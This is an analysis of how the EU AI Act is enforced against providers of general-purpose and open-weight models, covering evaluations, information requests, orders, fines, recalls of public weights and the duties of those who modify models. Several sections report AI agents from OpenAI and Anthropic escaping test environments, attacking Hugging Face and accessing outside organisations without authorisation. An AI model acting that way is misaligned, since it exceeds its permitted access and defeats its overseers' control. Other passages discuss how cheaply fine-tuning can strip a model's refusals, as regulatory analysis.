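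Article 3 requires the European Commission to judge an expert's independence by considering shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission, and contracts with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Because the Commission only has to consider these factors, a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The expert must also declare any interests, keep business secrets confidential and maintain suitable security.

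These rules may exclude some of the most experienced experts. OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss included tests by SecureBio, and the security firm Irregular has worked as a testing partner for Anthropic. A contract with Anthropic would count against an expert even in an evaluation of a Chinese open model, because the Commission considers links with any provider. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as very small.

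A provider can object to an expert, giving reasons. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria, if new facts cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

### What the published weights show

With an open model, the AI Office can do many of these things without adopting a decision or getting help from the provider. It can inspect the model's internal state and retrain the model to see how much of its refusal behaviour remains, and the provider has no record of the Office's questions. For a closed model, the Office would need the provider to supply either the weights or a version without safeguards.

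The files still leave much of the Office's work undone:

| What the AI Office wants to know | What it can learn from published weights | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | It can test them, with or without the refusals | The provider's own results, for comparison |
| Training compute | The number of parameters, one part of the estimate | The amount of training text, or the chips used and for how long |
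| Training data | Some passages that the model has memorised | The sources, the filters and any synthetic data |
| Precautions before release | Very little | The risk assessment, the tests and the reasons for publishing |
| Protections on the provider's own service | Nothing about filters that run outside the model | Details of filtering, monitoring and account checks |
| Versions not yet published | Nothing | Access to those versions |

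The fourth row matters most for proving a breach. If the AI Office finds that a systemic-risk model gives accurate instructions for making a pathogen, it has good evidence of danger. This does not prove that the provider failed to assess and mitigate the risk, because the provider may have run a competent test that missed the problem. To prove a breach, the Office would normally need to see what the provider tested and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

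Before an open model's weights are released, the AI Office can examine it only with the developer's cooperation or through a formal request for access, as with a closed model.

### Whether testing a downloaded model needs Article 92

Article 89 ("Monitoring Actions" on Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* page) allows the AI Office to take the actions necessary to monitor whether providers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. It does not require the Office to consult the Board or show that earlier answers were insufficient. If tests on a downloaded model count as monitoring, the Office can screen every new open release, including models below the upper tier. If the tests count as evaluations under Article 92, the Office can test a model only for one of the two purposes above.

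A provider could argue that Article 92 covers all evaluations, because it is the specific rule on the subject and its conditions apply before any request for access. On this view, the Office would avoid these conditions by calling the same test "monitoring". Developers of open models would also have less protection than developers of closed ones, since they would have no chance to object to the experts.

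The argument for treating the tests as monitoring seems stronger. Article 92 and its implementing regulation mostly deal with requiring companies to give access to private material, and downloading a public file does not require the provider to do anything. It would be odd if a student could test a model freely but the authority that supervises its developer needed a special legal ground. The provider would still have a chance to respond before the Commission designated the model or imposed a fine.

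Earlier practice gives this view some support. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the Office was one of three members of an international network that ran cyber tests on AI agents in July 2025. Neither Article 89 nor Article 92 applied until a year later, so the Commission evidently thought it could test models without them. But this was a joint research exercise, and the Office was not gathering evidence against a company.

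The safest course would be for the AI Office to screen downloaded models, then open a formal evaluation under Article 92 before relying on the results to establish a breach. A formal request could also help where a licence hinders testing, as Meta's terms for Llama 4 might for an office in the EU.

### Tests of Chinese open-weight models

On 9 October 2026 the Ukrainian news site LB.ua relayed a Politico report, which cited three EU officials, that the Commission's in-house research service (the Joint Research Centre) and the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) had begun testing Chinese open-weight models. ENISA's head confirmed the tests in an interview.

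Maciej Berestecki, a Commission spokesperson, described the Joint Research Centre's work as a comparative scientific analysis of the Chinese models' capabilities, performance, limitations and risks. The analysis also covers leading American and European models, and the centre is looking at possible scientific uses. The centre runs the Chinese models on its own secure infrastructure and has not negotiated special access or licences with their developers. Berestecki added that the Commission does not plan to use the models for its own needs.

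This work doesn't fit neatly under Article 92 or Article 89, because the Commission presents it as research. The AI Office could still use the results. It is legally the Commission itself, and the Joint Research Centre is part of the Commission, so no separate institution has to agree to share them. ENISA is a separate agency and has no enforcement powers over model providers. LB.ua did not name the models or report any results, so it is unclear whether the tests cover biology as well as cyber skills, or whether anyone has removed the models' refusals.

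Downloading an open-source model can avoid the wait for access that ENISA faced with two closed models. ENISA received access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after the model's launch on 3 September 2026, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. It waited five months for Anthropic's Mythos 5, from the company's first announcement in April until September, although Anthropic had agreed in principle in June. A Commission spokesperson confirmed both tests, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

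Article 55 sets duties for providers and gives no authority a right of access, although Clubic presents this as an early use of the article. Nothing reported about the two cases suggests that the Commission used Article 92, which it could do only from August. The Commission has not said whether pressure from members of the European Parliament influenced Anthropic's decision.

### The first formal requests

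The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after receiving them, when it sent AI developers requests for information. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, gives the date as 29 August. This must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week.

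The Commission sent requests on two subjects. It asked some developers, including some of the most advanced, about safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that it wanted to know:

- how they stop people or AI from stealing their models
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

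She did not name the companies. She said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv and Mondaq give the figure of 30 only for the copyright questions, though some later press reports also connect it with the safety questions.

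Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies do not have to answer a simple request about AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, but they do have to answer a request the Commission makes by formal decision. For models, Article 91 makes no such distinction and requires the provider to answer. In practice, the Commission seems to give companies a second chance. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not replying, according to Euractiv.

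In October, Virkkunen said that similar requests had gone to several Chinese companies, according to the Bulgarian site Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*. It is unclear which companies received them or whether the Commission asked about safety. The content of the requests matters for open models because a developer that has to explain only its training summary need not disclose whether it tested whether its model could help with weapons.

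Even the safety questions suit closed models better, because those about theft and monitoring are mostly irrelevant once the weights are public. The AI Office would learn more about an open model by asking what the developer tested before release and whether it tried fine-tuning the model as an attacker might.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's most detailed questions so far concern two developers of closed models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed three outside organisations without authorisation. By 9 October the Commission had asked both companies for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed were insufficient,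 according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission went on to ask how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, each company had received two requests, and the Commission had their replies on 24 November.

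On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If the replies are insufficient, the Commission will also meet the condition for evaluating the companies' compliance under Article 92.

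Formal proceedings might not lead to a quick decision. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Whether the Act covers models still under test

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced on Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* page, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a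 deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an agent that escapes by accident.

Neither exclusion covers a model already on the market. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face attack was Sol, the company's flagship according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, the fact that it was running a test would be a weak defence.

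It is harder to say whether the Act applies to a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. One argument that it does is that the duties to address risks from a model's development and to notify the Commission early would achieve little if the Act applied only from release. The people who spoke to Bloomberg made a similar argument, suggesting that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company could answer that the exclusions are explicit, and that a duty to consider risks from development can be enforced once the model is on the market.

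The dispute matters even more for open models, although none was involved in these incidents. If the exclusions apply until release, the developer of an open model could refuse to answer questions or give access until the weights were public, and by then nobody could take them back. The Commission would have a better case if the model were an improved version of one already published. It counts versions from the same pre-training run as one model, so it could argue that this model is already on the market.

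### Staff, experts and computing power

A small group does much of this work. Stan put the unit responsible for evaluations at 36 staff in July 2026. That same month, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament in a reply that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The counts may differ because they were made at different times or because people define the unit differently.

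The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office in the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain wants the EU to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports. That is more than twice the combined size of the current safety and compliance teams, which also have other work. The Office will also have to divide its attention between models and the AI systems that the Omnibus placed under it.

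The scientific panel's 60 members add expertise but are not full-time staff. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Office has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models. Article 89(2) gives those companies the right to complain that a provider has broken the Act. For open models, the whistleblower tool may be the most useful, because employees can report internal tests that outsiders could not discover from the weights.

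With so few staff, the Office has to choose which risks to examine first. Virkkunen said in October that the risks currently lie mainly in cybersecurity, but warned that advanced models could later help develop biological weapons, cash.ch reports. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that cyber risks could be a starting point, but cautioned against ignoring biological risks just because there has been no visible "warning shot".

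Testing large open models also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. The AI Office would need about 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load them, and far more to retrain the model as a well-funded attacker might.

In a July 2026 action plan, the European Commission (2026) promised that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre would build a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity, including in simulated environments. The Commission also plans a separate EU evaluation capacity to support the AI Office's regulatory work, and expects it to be operational in 2027. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups ask the EU to build the means to verify providers' claims about their compute use and test results. The AI Office could use a testing centre to repeat a provider's evaluations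 of an open model, but it would also need people who can audit training records to verify the provider's compute figure.

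## Orders and fines once the weights are public

If the AI Office finds a problem through its questions or tests, the Commission can demand changes from the provider under Article 93 of the AI Act and fine it under Article 101. Both powers apply only to the provider, which limits their value once other people hold copies of the weights.

### What the Commission can demand

The Act uses the word "request" for these demands. But the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply, so in practice they are orders. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, where necessary and appropriate, ask a provider to:

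- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the documentation and copyright duties and the duty to appoint an EU representative
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
- restrict the supply of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it

The first point does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If the developer of a systemic-risk model never tested it for weapons risks, the Commission cannot use this point to order the tests. It could fine the developer for the breach, or evaluate the model itself and then order mitigation. Recital 164, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, describes requests for measures as a way to enforce providers' obligations in general, but a recital cannot add Article 55 to the first point.

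The second point requires a formal evaluation, so tests that the AI Office runs on a downloaded model during ordinary monitoring may not be enough to support an order.

The Commission can order a provider to mitigate a risk without showing that the provider was at fault. A provider may have tested its model competently before release and still missed a danger that appeared when someone built better tools around the model. The provider would have a good defence against a fine, but the Commission could still order it to reduce the risk.

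Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under an EU law on product safety checks. The relevant article, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), requires an authority to state the exact grounds for an order and tell the company how to challenge it. The authority must give the company at least 10 working days to respond before issuing the order, unless the matter is too urgent.

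### Orders against models below the upper tier

Article 93 does not say clearly which of its measures apply to models without a systemic-risk classification. For an open-source model in the lower tier, the position seems to be this:

| Measure | Available for an open-source model below the upper tier? |
|---|---|
| Order to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | Yes, but only for the copyright policy, the training summary and cooperation with the authorities |
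| Order to mitigate a systemic risk | Possibly, if an evaluation of the provider's compliance raises the concern |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes on the wording, but hard to justify if the provider has broken no rule |
| Binding commitments | No |

The Commission can order mitigation even if a model has not been classified as posing systemic risk, because Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate any general-purpose model for compliance and Article 93 does not expressly require that classification. However, the Act defines systemic risk by reference to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the Commission can prove such a risk, it can probably also designate the model, which would give it a firmer basis for an order.

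The Commission's power to order restriction, withdrawal or recall does not depend on a model's tier. The legislators did attach a condition to mitigation orders, which suggests that they deliberately left it out here. On this reading, the Commission could order the recall of a small open model that gave unusually good instructions for making a pathogen.

The provider's best argument would be that Article 93 exists to enforce duties, as recital 164 indicates, and that providers of models without systemic-risk status have no duty to prevent weapons risks. The Commission might then cite a real but unrelated breach, such as a missing summary of training content. That would be risky, because the Court of Justice can annul a decision that uses a power for a purpose other than the one it was granted for. Designating the model as having systemic risk first is slower but avoids both problems.

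### Commitments in place of orders

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. If, during that dialogue, the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a finding that it broke the law.

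A provider of open weights can promise little about copies that people already have, but it can make substantial commitments about its next model. For instance, it could commit to testing how fine-tuning changes the model, keeping the weights private until outside evaluators have finished, or giving the AI Office the full results a month before publication. The Commission must take commitments into account when it sets a fine, which gives the provider a reason to offer them early.

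The sanction for breaking a commitment is less clear. Under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its binding commitments, if the decision to close the case relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. But Article 101 of the AI Act does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine. The Commission might have to prove that the provider also breached the Act, or request the same measure again and fine the provider if it refuses.

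### Interim measures

The same regulation gives the Commission a faster option. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under Article 5(3), the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, and these can include preventing a model from being made available on the market. It must show:

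- urgency, because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects
- a prima facie infringement, meaning evidence that appears at first sight to show a breach of the Act

Supplying a model for free also counts as making it available, so the Commission could use an interim measure against a free download. In urgent cases, it can act without giving the provider 10 working days to respond.

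The infringement requirement limits the Commission's power to order interim measures more than the urgency requirement does. Suppose an open-source model not classified as posing systemic risk turns out to be very good at attacking hospital networks, and its provider has published a training summary and has a copyright policy. The danger may be urgent, but the provider has broken no rule, so the Commission cannot order an interim measure.

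Article 5(3) covers only the period before proceedings open and does not say how long a measure can last. Article 101 does not mention disobeying an interim measure, so the Commission would have to fine the provider for the underlying breach. It could instead request the same restriction under Article 93, since ignoring such a request is a ground for a fine. A provider could also dispute the legal basis of interim measures, because Article 93 does not mention them.

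### From opening a case to a fine

The Commission can request information, evaluate a model and order measures without opening proceedings. It opens them when it is considering a fine, and the case then goes through these steps:

1. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings.
2. The provider can see the documents on which the findings rely and has at least 21 days to reply in writing.
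3. The Commission either imposes a fine or closes the case by decision.
4. The provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes, and the provider must write it in an official EU language. The provider must also supply translations of any supporting documents written in other languages, so a Chinese developer would have to translate its internal test reports from Chinese if it wanted to rely on them. The Commission can extend the deadline if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons.

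The provider receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts, whom the provider names to the Commission, can normally see the complete documents under strict conditions. In a case about biological weapons, the evidence might include instructions the model gave for making a pathogen. The regulation has no specific rule for hazardous information. The Commission could try to treat it as confidential, but the provider's experts would need to see enough of it to contest the finding.

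The Commission has five years after a breach to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, the period starts when the breach ends. The period restarts if the Commission requests information or access, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens a case, but it normally cannot exceed ten years in total. Court proceedings suspend the period.

If a developer publishes weights without assessing their risks, it is unclear when the breach ends. The developer could argue that it ended when the developer deleted its download page. The Commission could respond that the duty to assess and mitigate risks covers the model's use, which continues on other people's computers. Because the Commission has five years to act, the end date would rarely determine whether it can impose a fine, but the duration of the breach also affects how large the fine should be.

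The transition period for models from before August 2025 also affects which conduct the Commission can fine. The law firm Wilson Sonsini therefore advises providers to confirm which of their models it covers and to document why.

### How large a fine can be

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The two figures are equal when 3% of turnover is €15 million:

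€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

Below €500 million of turnover, the ceiling is €15 million. Above that, the percentage sets the ceiling:

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion |

In the first row, the maximum fine for a small open-model developer is three quarters of a year's turnover. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* notes that the Act's general penalties cap fines for small companies at the lower of the two amounts. Article 101 has no such rule. The Commission must still keep the fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so a small developer would be unlikely to receive the maximum.

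Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules, giving false or incomplete information, refusing access to a model and ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. Christoph contradicts this by giving a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. The lower figures probably come from the Act's general penalties, which Sorena says apply them to incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

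For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine for refusing to answer the AI Office is €60 million, not the €20 million that Christoph's figure implies. The AI Office often has no other way to learn what the developer of an open model tested before release. If the fine for refusing to answer were much lower than the fine for a breach, developers with something to hide would have a reason to stay silent.

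Article 101 is also less severe in that its first paragraph allows the Commission to impose only fines, although the article elsewhere mentions "periodic penalty payments", which build up for each day of disobedience. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 mentions these payments too, but an implementing act cannot create a penalty that the AI Act does not provide. A developer that refuses to take down its weights would therefore probably face one fine rather than daily charges, although the Commission could make a new request and start the process again.

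### What a recall can do to public weights

Suppose a developer outside the EU publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model and also sells access to it through its own service to several European companies. Two months later, an Article 92 evaluation finds that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen once someone has removed its refusals. By then, several file-sharing sites (mirrors) host copies. The Commission orders the developer to withdraw and recall the model.

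If the developer cooperates, this is what changes:

| Where the model is | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| Official download page | The developer deletes the files or blocks visitors from the EU |
| The developer's own service | It switches the service off in the EU, or adds filters and account checks if the Commission accepts these |
| Later versions | It tests them and improves their safeguards before publication |
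| EU business customers | It tells them to stop using the model and ends support and updates |
| Copies on mirrors | It can ask the hosts to delete them, but cannot make them do so |
| Copies on private computers | It can publish a warning and ask people to delete them |

The Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal" for AI systems, but Article 93 uses the words for models, so the Commission would have to apply the definitions by analogy. According to the European Commission's page for Article 3, a recall aims to have an AI system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled, while a withdrawal aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

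A recall is also a measure "aiming to achieve" these results, so the developer must make a serious effort but would not necessarily disobey the order if copies survived. It would be unfair to fine a company for failing to delete files from strangers' computers. The Commission would do better to list specific steps, such as deleting the official files, writing to known customers and sending removal requests to the main hosting sites.

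The developer's licence will not help much to limit use of a model once its weights are public. Standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 grant irrevocable rights, so people who obtained the model lawfully can keep using and sharing it under those terms. A licence that let the developer cancel everyone's rights might help against businesses, but would hardly deter someone who wanted to make a weapon.

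The Commission cannot send the same order to mirror sites, because Article 93 applies only to providers. A site that stores someone else's files is not a provider, since it did not develop the model or release it under its own name. Hosts may have duties under other laws, and many would probably remove a model at its developer's request, but the AI Act gives the Commission no power to make them remove it.

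A recall order does not directly bind European customers that run the model on their own servers, and their copies still work. But a company with lawyers, insurers and a reputation to protect will usually stop using a model that its developer has recalled over a weapons risk. If it does not, the Commission would normally have to leave action against the company's product to a national authority.

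The main objection to recalling open weights is that honest users comply while criminals keep their copies. A hospital that uses the model to summarise records might have to replace it, and a laboratory might lose a research tool. The provider could argue that the order fails Article 93's requirement to be "appropriate" if it burdens these users and leaves the most dangerous ones unaffected.

The objection is weaker in the first days after release, when few people have the model, and for misuse by people who would not search for an unofficial copy. It is strong once a model has been public for a year, and the Commission might then reduce more harm by ordering mitigation that does not depend on control of the weights. The developer of a model that is good at hacking could tell software companies which flaws the model finds and help fix them. The developer of a model with dangerous biological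 knowledge could warn companies that sell synthetic DNA about the orders an attacker might place.

### Developers with no assets in the EU

The Act binds providers outside the EU, but collecting a fine from them is harder. The Commission has five years to enforce a fine after the decision becomes final, and a member state can act at its request. Authorities in the EU can seize a provider's bank accounts, property or any money that European customers owe it. Courts elsewhere generally do not collect another government's regulatory fines, so a developer with no such assets in Europe could refuse to pay.

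The Commission can send letters and orders to the provider's EU representative, but Article 101 lets it fine only the provider. The representative must also end the arrangement if it suspects a breach, which could leave the Commission without a contact when it most needs one.

The Commission has more influence over a developer that wants to do business in Europe. Moonshot and other companies that publish weights may also sell access to their models, and they could lose European customers because of an order even if they never paid the fine. The Commission could also still collect the fine from a company that opens a European office within the five-year collection period. A developer that earns nothing in the EU, and publishes mainly to build its reputation or serve its home market, has much less to lose.

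The developer's own government may object as well. Bloomberg reports that the planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Those cases would show how the Commission handles preliminary findings and fines, but not whether it can enforce a recall of public weights, because the models are closed and both companies have business in Europe to protect.

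### Acting before release

An order before publication avoids most of these difficulties because the developer still has the only copies of the weights. But the time available can be very short. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and a provider normally has 10 working days to respond to a proposed order, so the Commission would have had to send its grounds on the first day of the delay and decide on the last. An interim measure could be quicker, but would require evidence of an infringement before the model was on the market.

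Sources disagree on whether there can be such an infringement. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) states that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. According to the official, the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

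This approach can work for a closed model, because the developer can shut it down after an incident. If the Commission applied it to an open model, it would wait until the weights were public, when a recall could no longer retrieve them. However, the official was discussing models that escaped by accident. A finished model with an announced release date is no longer only being tested, so the Commission could reasonably treat it differently.

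The Commission's best evidence before release would be a breach of a duty that clearly applies by then, such as the duty to notify it of a systemic-risk model. If a developer announces an open release of a very large model without having sent notice, the Commission has a prima facie infringement and could try to stop the release while it investigates. The Commission would find it harder to stop a developer that sent its notice on time, even if that developer's model were more dangerous.

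An order would also cover only the EU, because the Act defines "making available" as supply on the EU market. A developer could comply by blocking European visitors and publishing the weights everywhere else. Someone would soon copy the files to a site that Europeans could reach, and the Commission could not control that copy either.

Binding commitments could avoid this limit, because a provider can promise more than the Commission could order. It could agree to delay publication worldwide until the AI Office had seen its tests, or to remove dangerous biological information from the training data, which would make every copy safer wherever people downloaded it. The AI Office could raise such commitments as soon as it receives the compute notice. For a provider that wants European customers, they may be less of a burden than an investigation in the weeks before release.

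## Who answers for modified copies of an open model

The Commission can issue orders and fines only to a model's provider, but someone else may have changed the copy of an open model that does harm. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people can modify or fine-tune models "into new models". A new model would need its own provider. The Act does not specify how large the change has to be, so the Commission set a rule based on compute in the Guidelines. Very few people who alter an open model come under that rule.

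### The one-third rule

The European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training the Commission counts as work on the same model.

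A modifier may not know how much compute the original developer used. In FIZ Karlsruhe's *GPAI Consultation*, a research institute questioned whether compute rules are workable at all when the necessary figures are often unavailable. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Guidelines provide two substitutes:

- For a systemic-risk model, the line is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
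- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The Commission uses 10^23 as a rough lower limit for general-purpose models.

The April 2025 draft used fixed compute thresholds. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a modifier would have taken on the basic duties above 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The final threshold is relative because training a large model on the same amount of new text takes more compute than training a small one. It is also far more lenient for large models. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is about 4,000 times the draft's figure.

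### What it takes to cross the line

If a modifier retrains the whole model, the parameter count cancels out of the simple compute formula, so the modifier exceeds the threshold only by training on more than a third as much text as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is 5.2 trillion tokens.

The longest retraining attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens. This is how the same amount of text would compare with the line for two well-known open models:

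| Original model | Original compute (FLOP) | One third | Fine-tune on 300 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 7.3 × 10^20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^19 |

In both cases, the fine-tune would have to be roughly 17,000 times larger to reach the threshold. Removing refusals usually takes much less training than that attack did.

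Even a rich attacker could stay below the threshold. At the chip speed in the Guidelines' own example, a third of Llama 3.1's training compute takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, with a seven-figure budget, could not afford that. Reaching the threshold for DeepSeek-V3 would cost only about $1.2 million, because DeepSeek trained it so efficiently. The rule is stricter for models that were cheap to train, even if they are just as capable.

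The Commission calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and expects few modifications to meet it for now. Writing about the draft version, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the AI Office knew of no existing modification that would trigger the systemic-risk duties.

The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Guidelines do not settle whether several changes by the same modifier count together. Counting them together would fit the Commission's view of a model's lifecycle. Even then, four unrelated developers could each add a fifth of the original compute, one after another, without any of them exceeding the compute threshold.

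A similar gap exists around the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company trains an open model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a second company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25, but the second company used only 22% of the original compute, so under the criterion it is not a provider. The draft Guidelines would have covered a modifier that took the combined total over the threshold, according to *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a December 2025 legal analysis by Hacker and Holweg. They supported this rule because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the safety duties by splitting the training between them, but the final Guidelines dropped it.

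### The duties of a modifier who becomes a provider

A modifier above the threshold has limited duties if the original model is not a systemic-risk model. Its documentation needs to describe only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative. A modifier that publishes its version under a licence that qualifies for the open-source exemption does not need the documentation or a representative.

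If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the safety duties of Article 55. Recital 109 limits a modifier's obligations to the modification in general terms, so a modifier could argue that it need only assess the risks its change has added. The Guidelines apply this limit to documentation, copyright and training data, but do not mention it for the safety duties.

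A company can also become a model's provider without changing the model. If the original developer supplied the model outside the EU and clearly excluded its use on the EU market, a company that builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the provider. That company then has all of a provider's duties, even though it knows little about how the model was trained.

### Copies with the safeguards removed

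Someone who removes the refusals from an open model will normally use thousands of times less compute than the threshold at which a modifier takes on a model provider's duties. Below the threshold they have none of those duties, even if they publish the modified model and many people download it, so the Commission cannot fine them or order them to take it down. An attacker who keeps the copy private would have no duties under any version of the rule, because they never place it on the market.

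The Guidelines leave some room for a different answer. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* treats whether the change is significant as the real test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb, and Orrick agrees that compute is not the only possible trigger. On this reading, someone who made a small modification that greatly increased systemic risk could become a provider.

The European Commission has made that reading hard to enforce. In its published answers, it states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it defines as cases where the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. A modifier who relied on that answer would have a good defence against a fine.

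It is also debatable whether removing refusals changes a model's systemic risk. The Commission disregards safeguards when it classifies models, so a modifier could argue that the risk existed before the modification. The Commission could reply that recital 110 lists the removal of guardrails among the things that affect systemic risk, and that a modification can increase a risk that already exists. The Commission's argument seems stronger, and its case would be easier to make against someone who trained new knowledge of pathogens into a model, since that also changes the model's capabilities.

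Alternatively, Hacker and Holweg suggest applying a rule from Article 25 to models by analogy. Under that rule, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system becomes its provider. But they would let a company avoid becoming the provider by choosing a fantasy name, which an anonymous uploader would probably do anyway.

### What the original provider had to foresee

The European Commission gives modifiers above the threshold their own safety duties because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such large changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should consider the smaller changes it can foresee. Removing refusals is the most predictable change, and signatories to the Code of Practice commit to testing for fine-tuning attacks. The provider of a systemic-risk model therefore has to address copies with refusals removed in its risk assessment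 before release.

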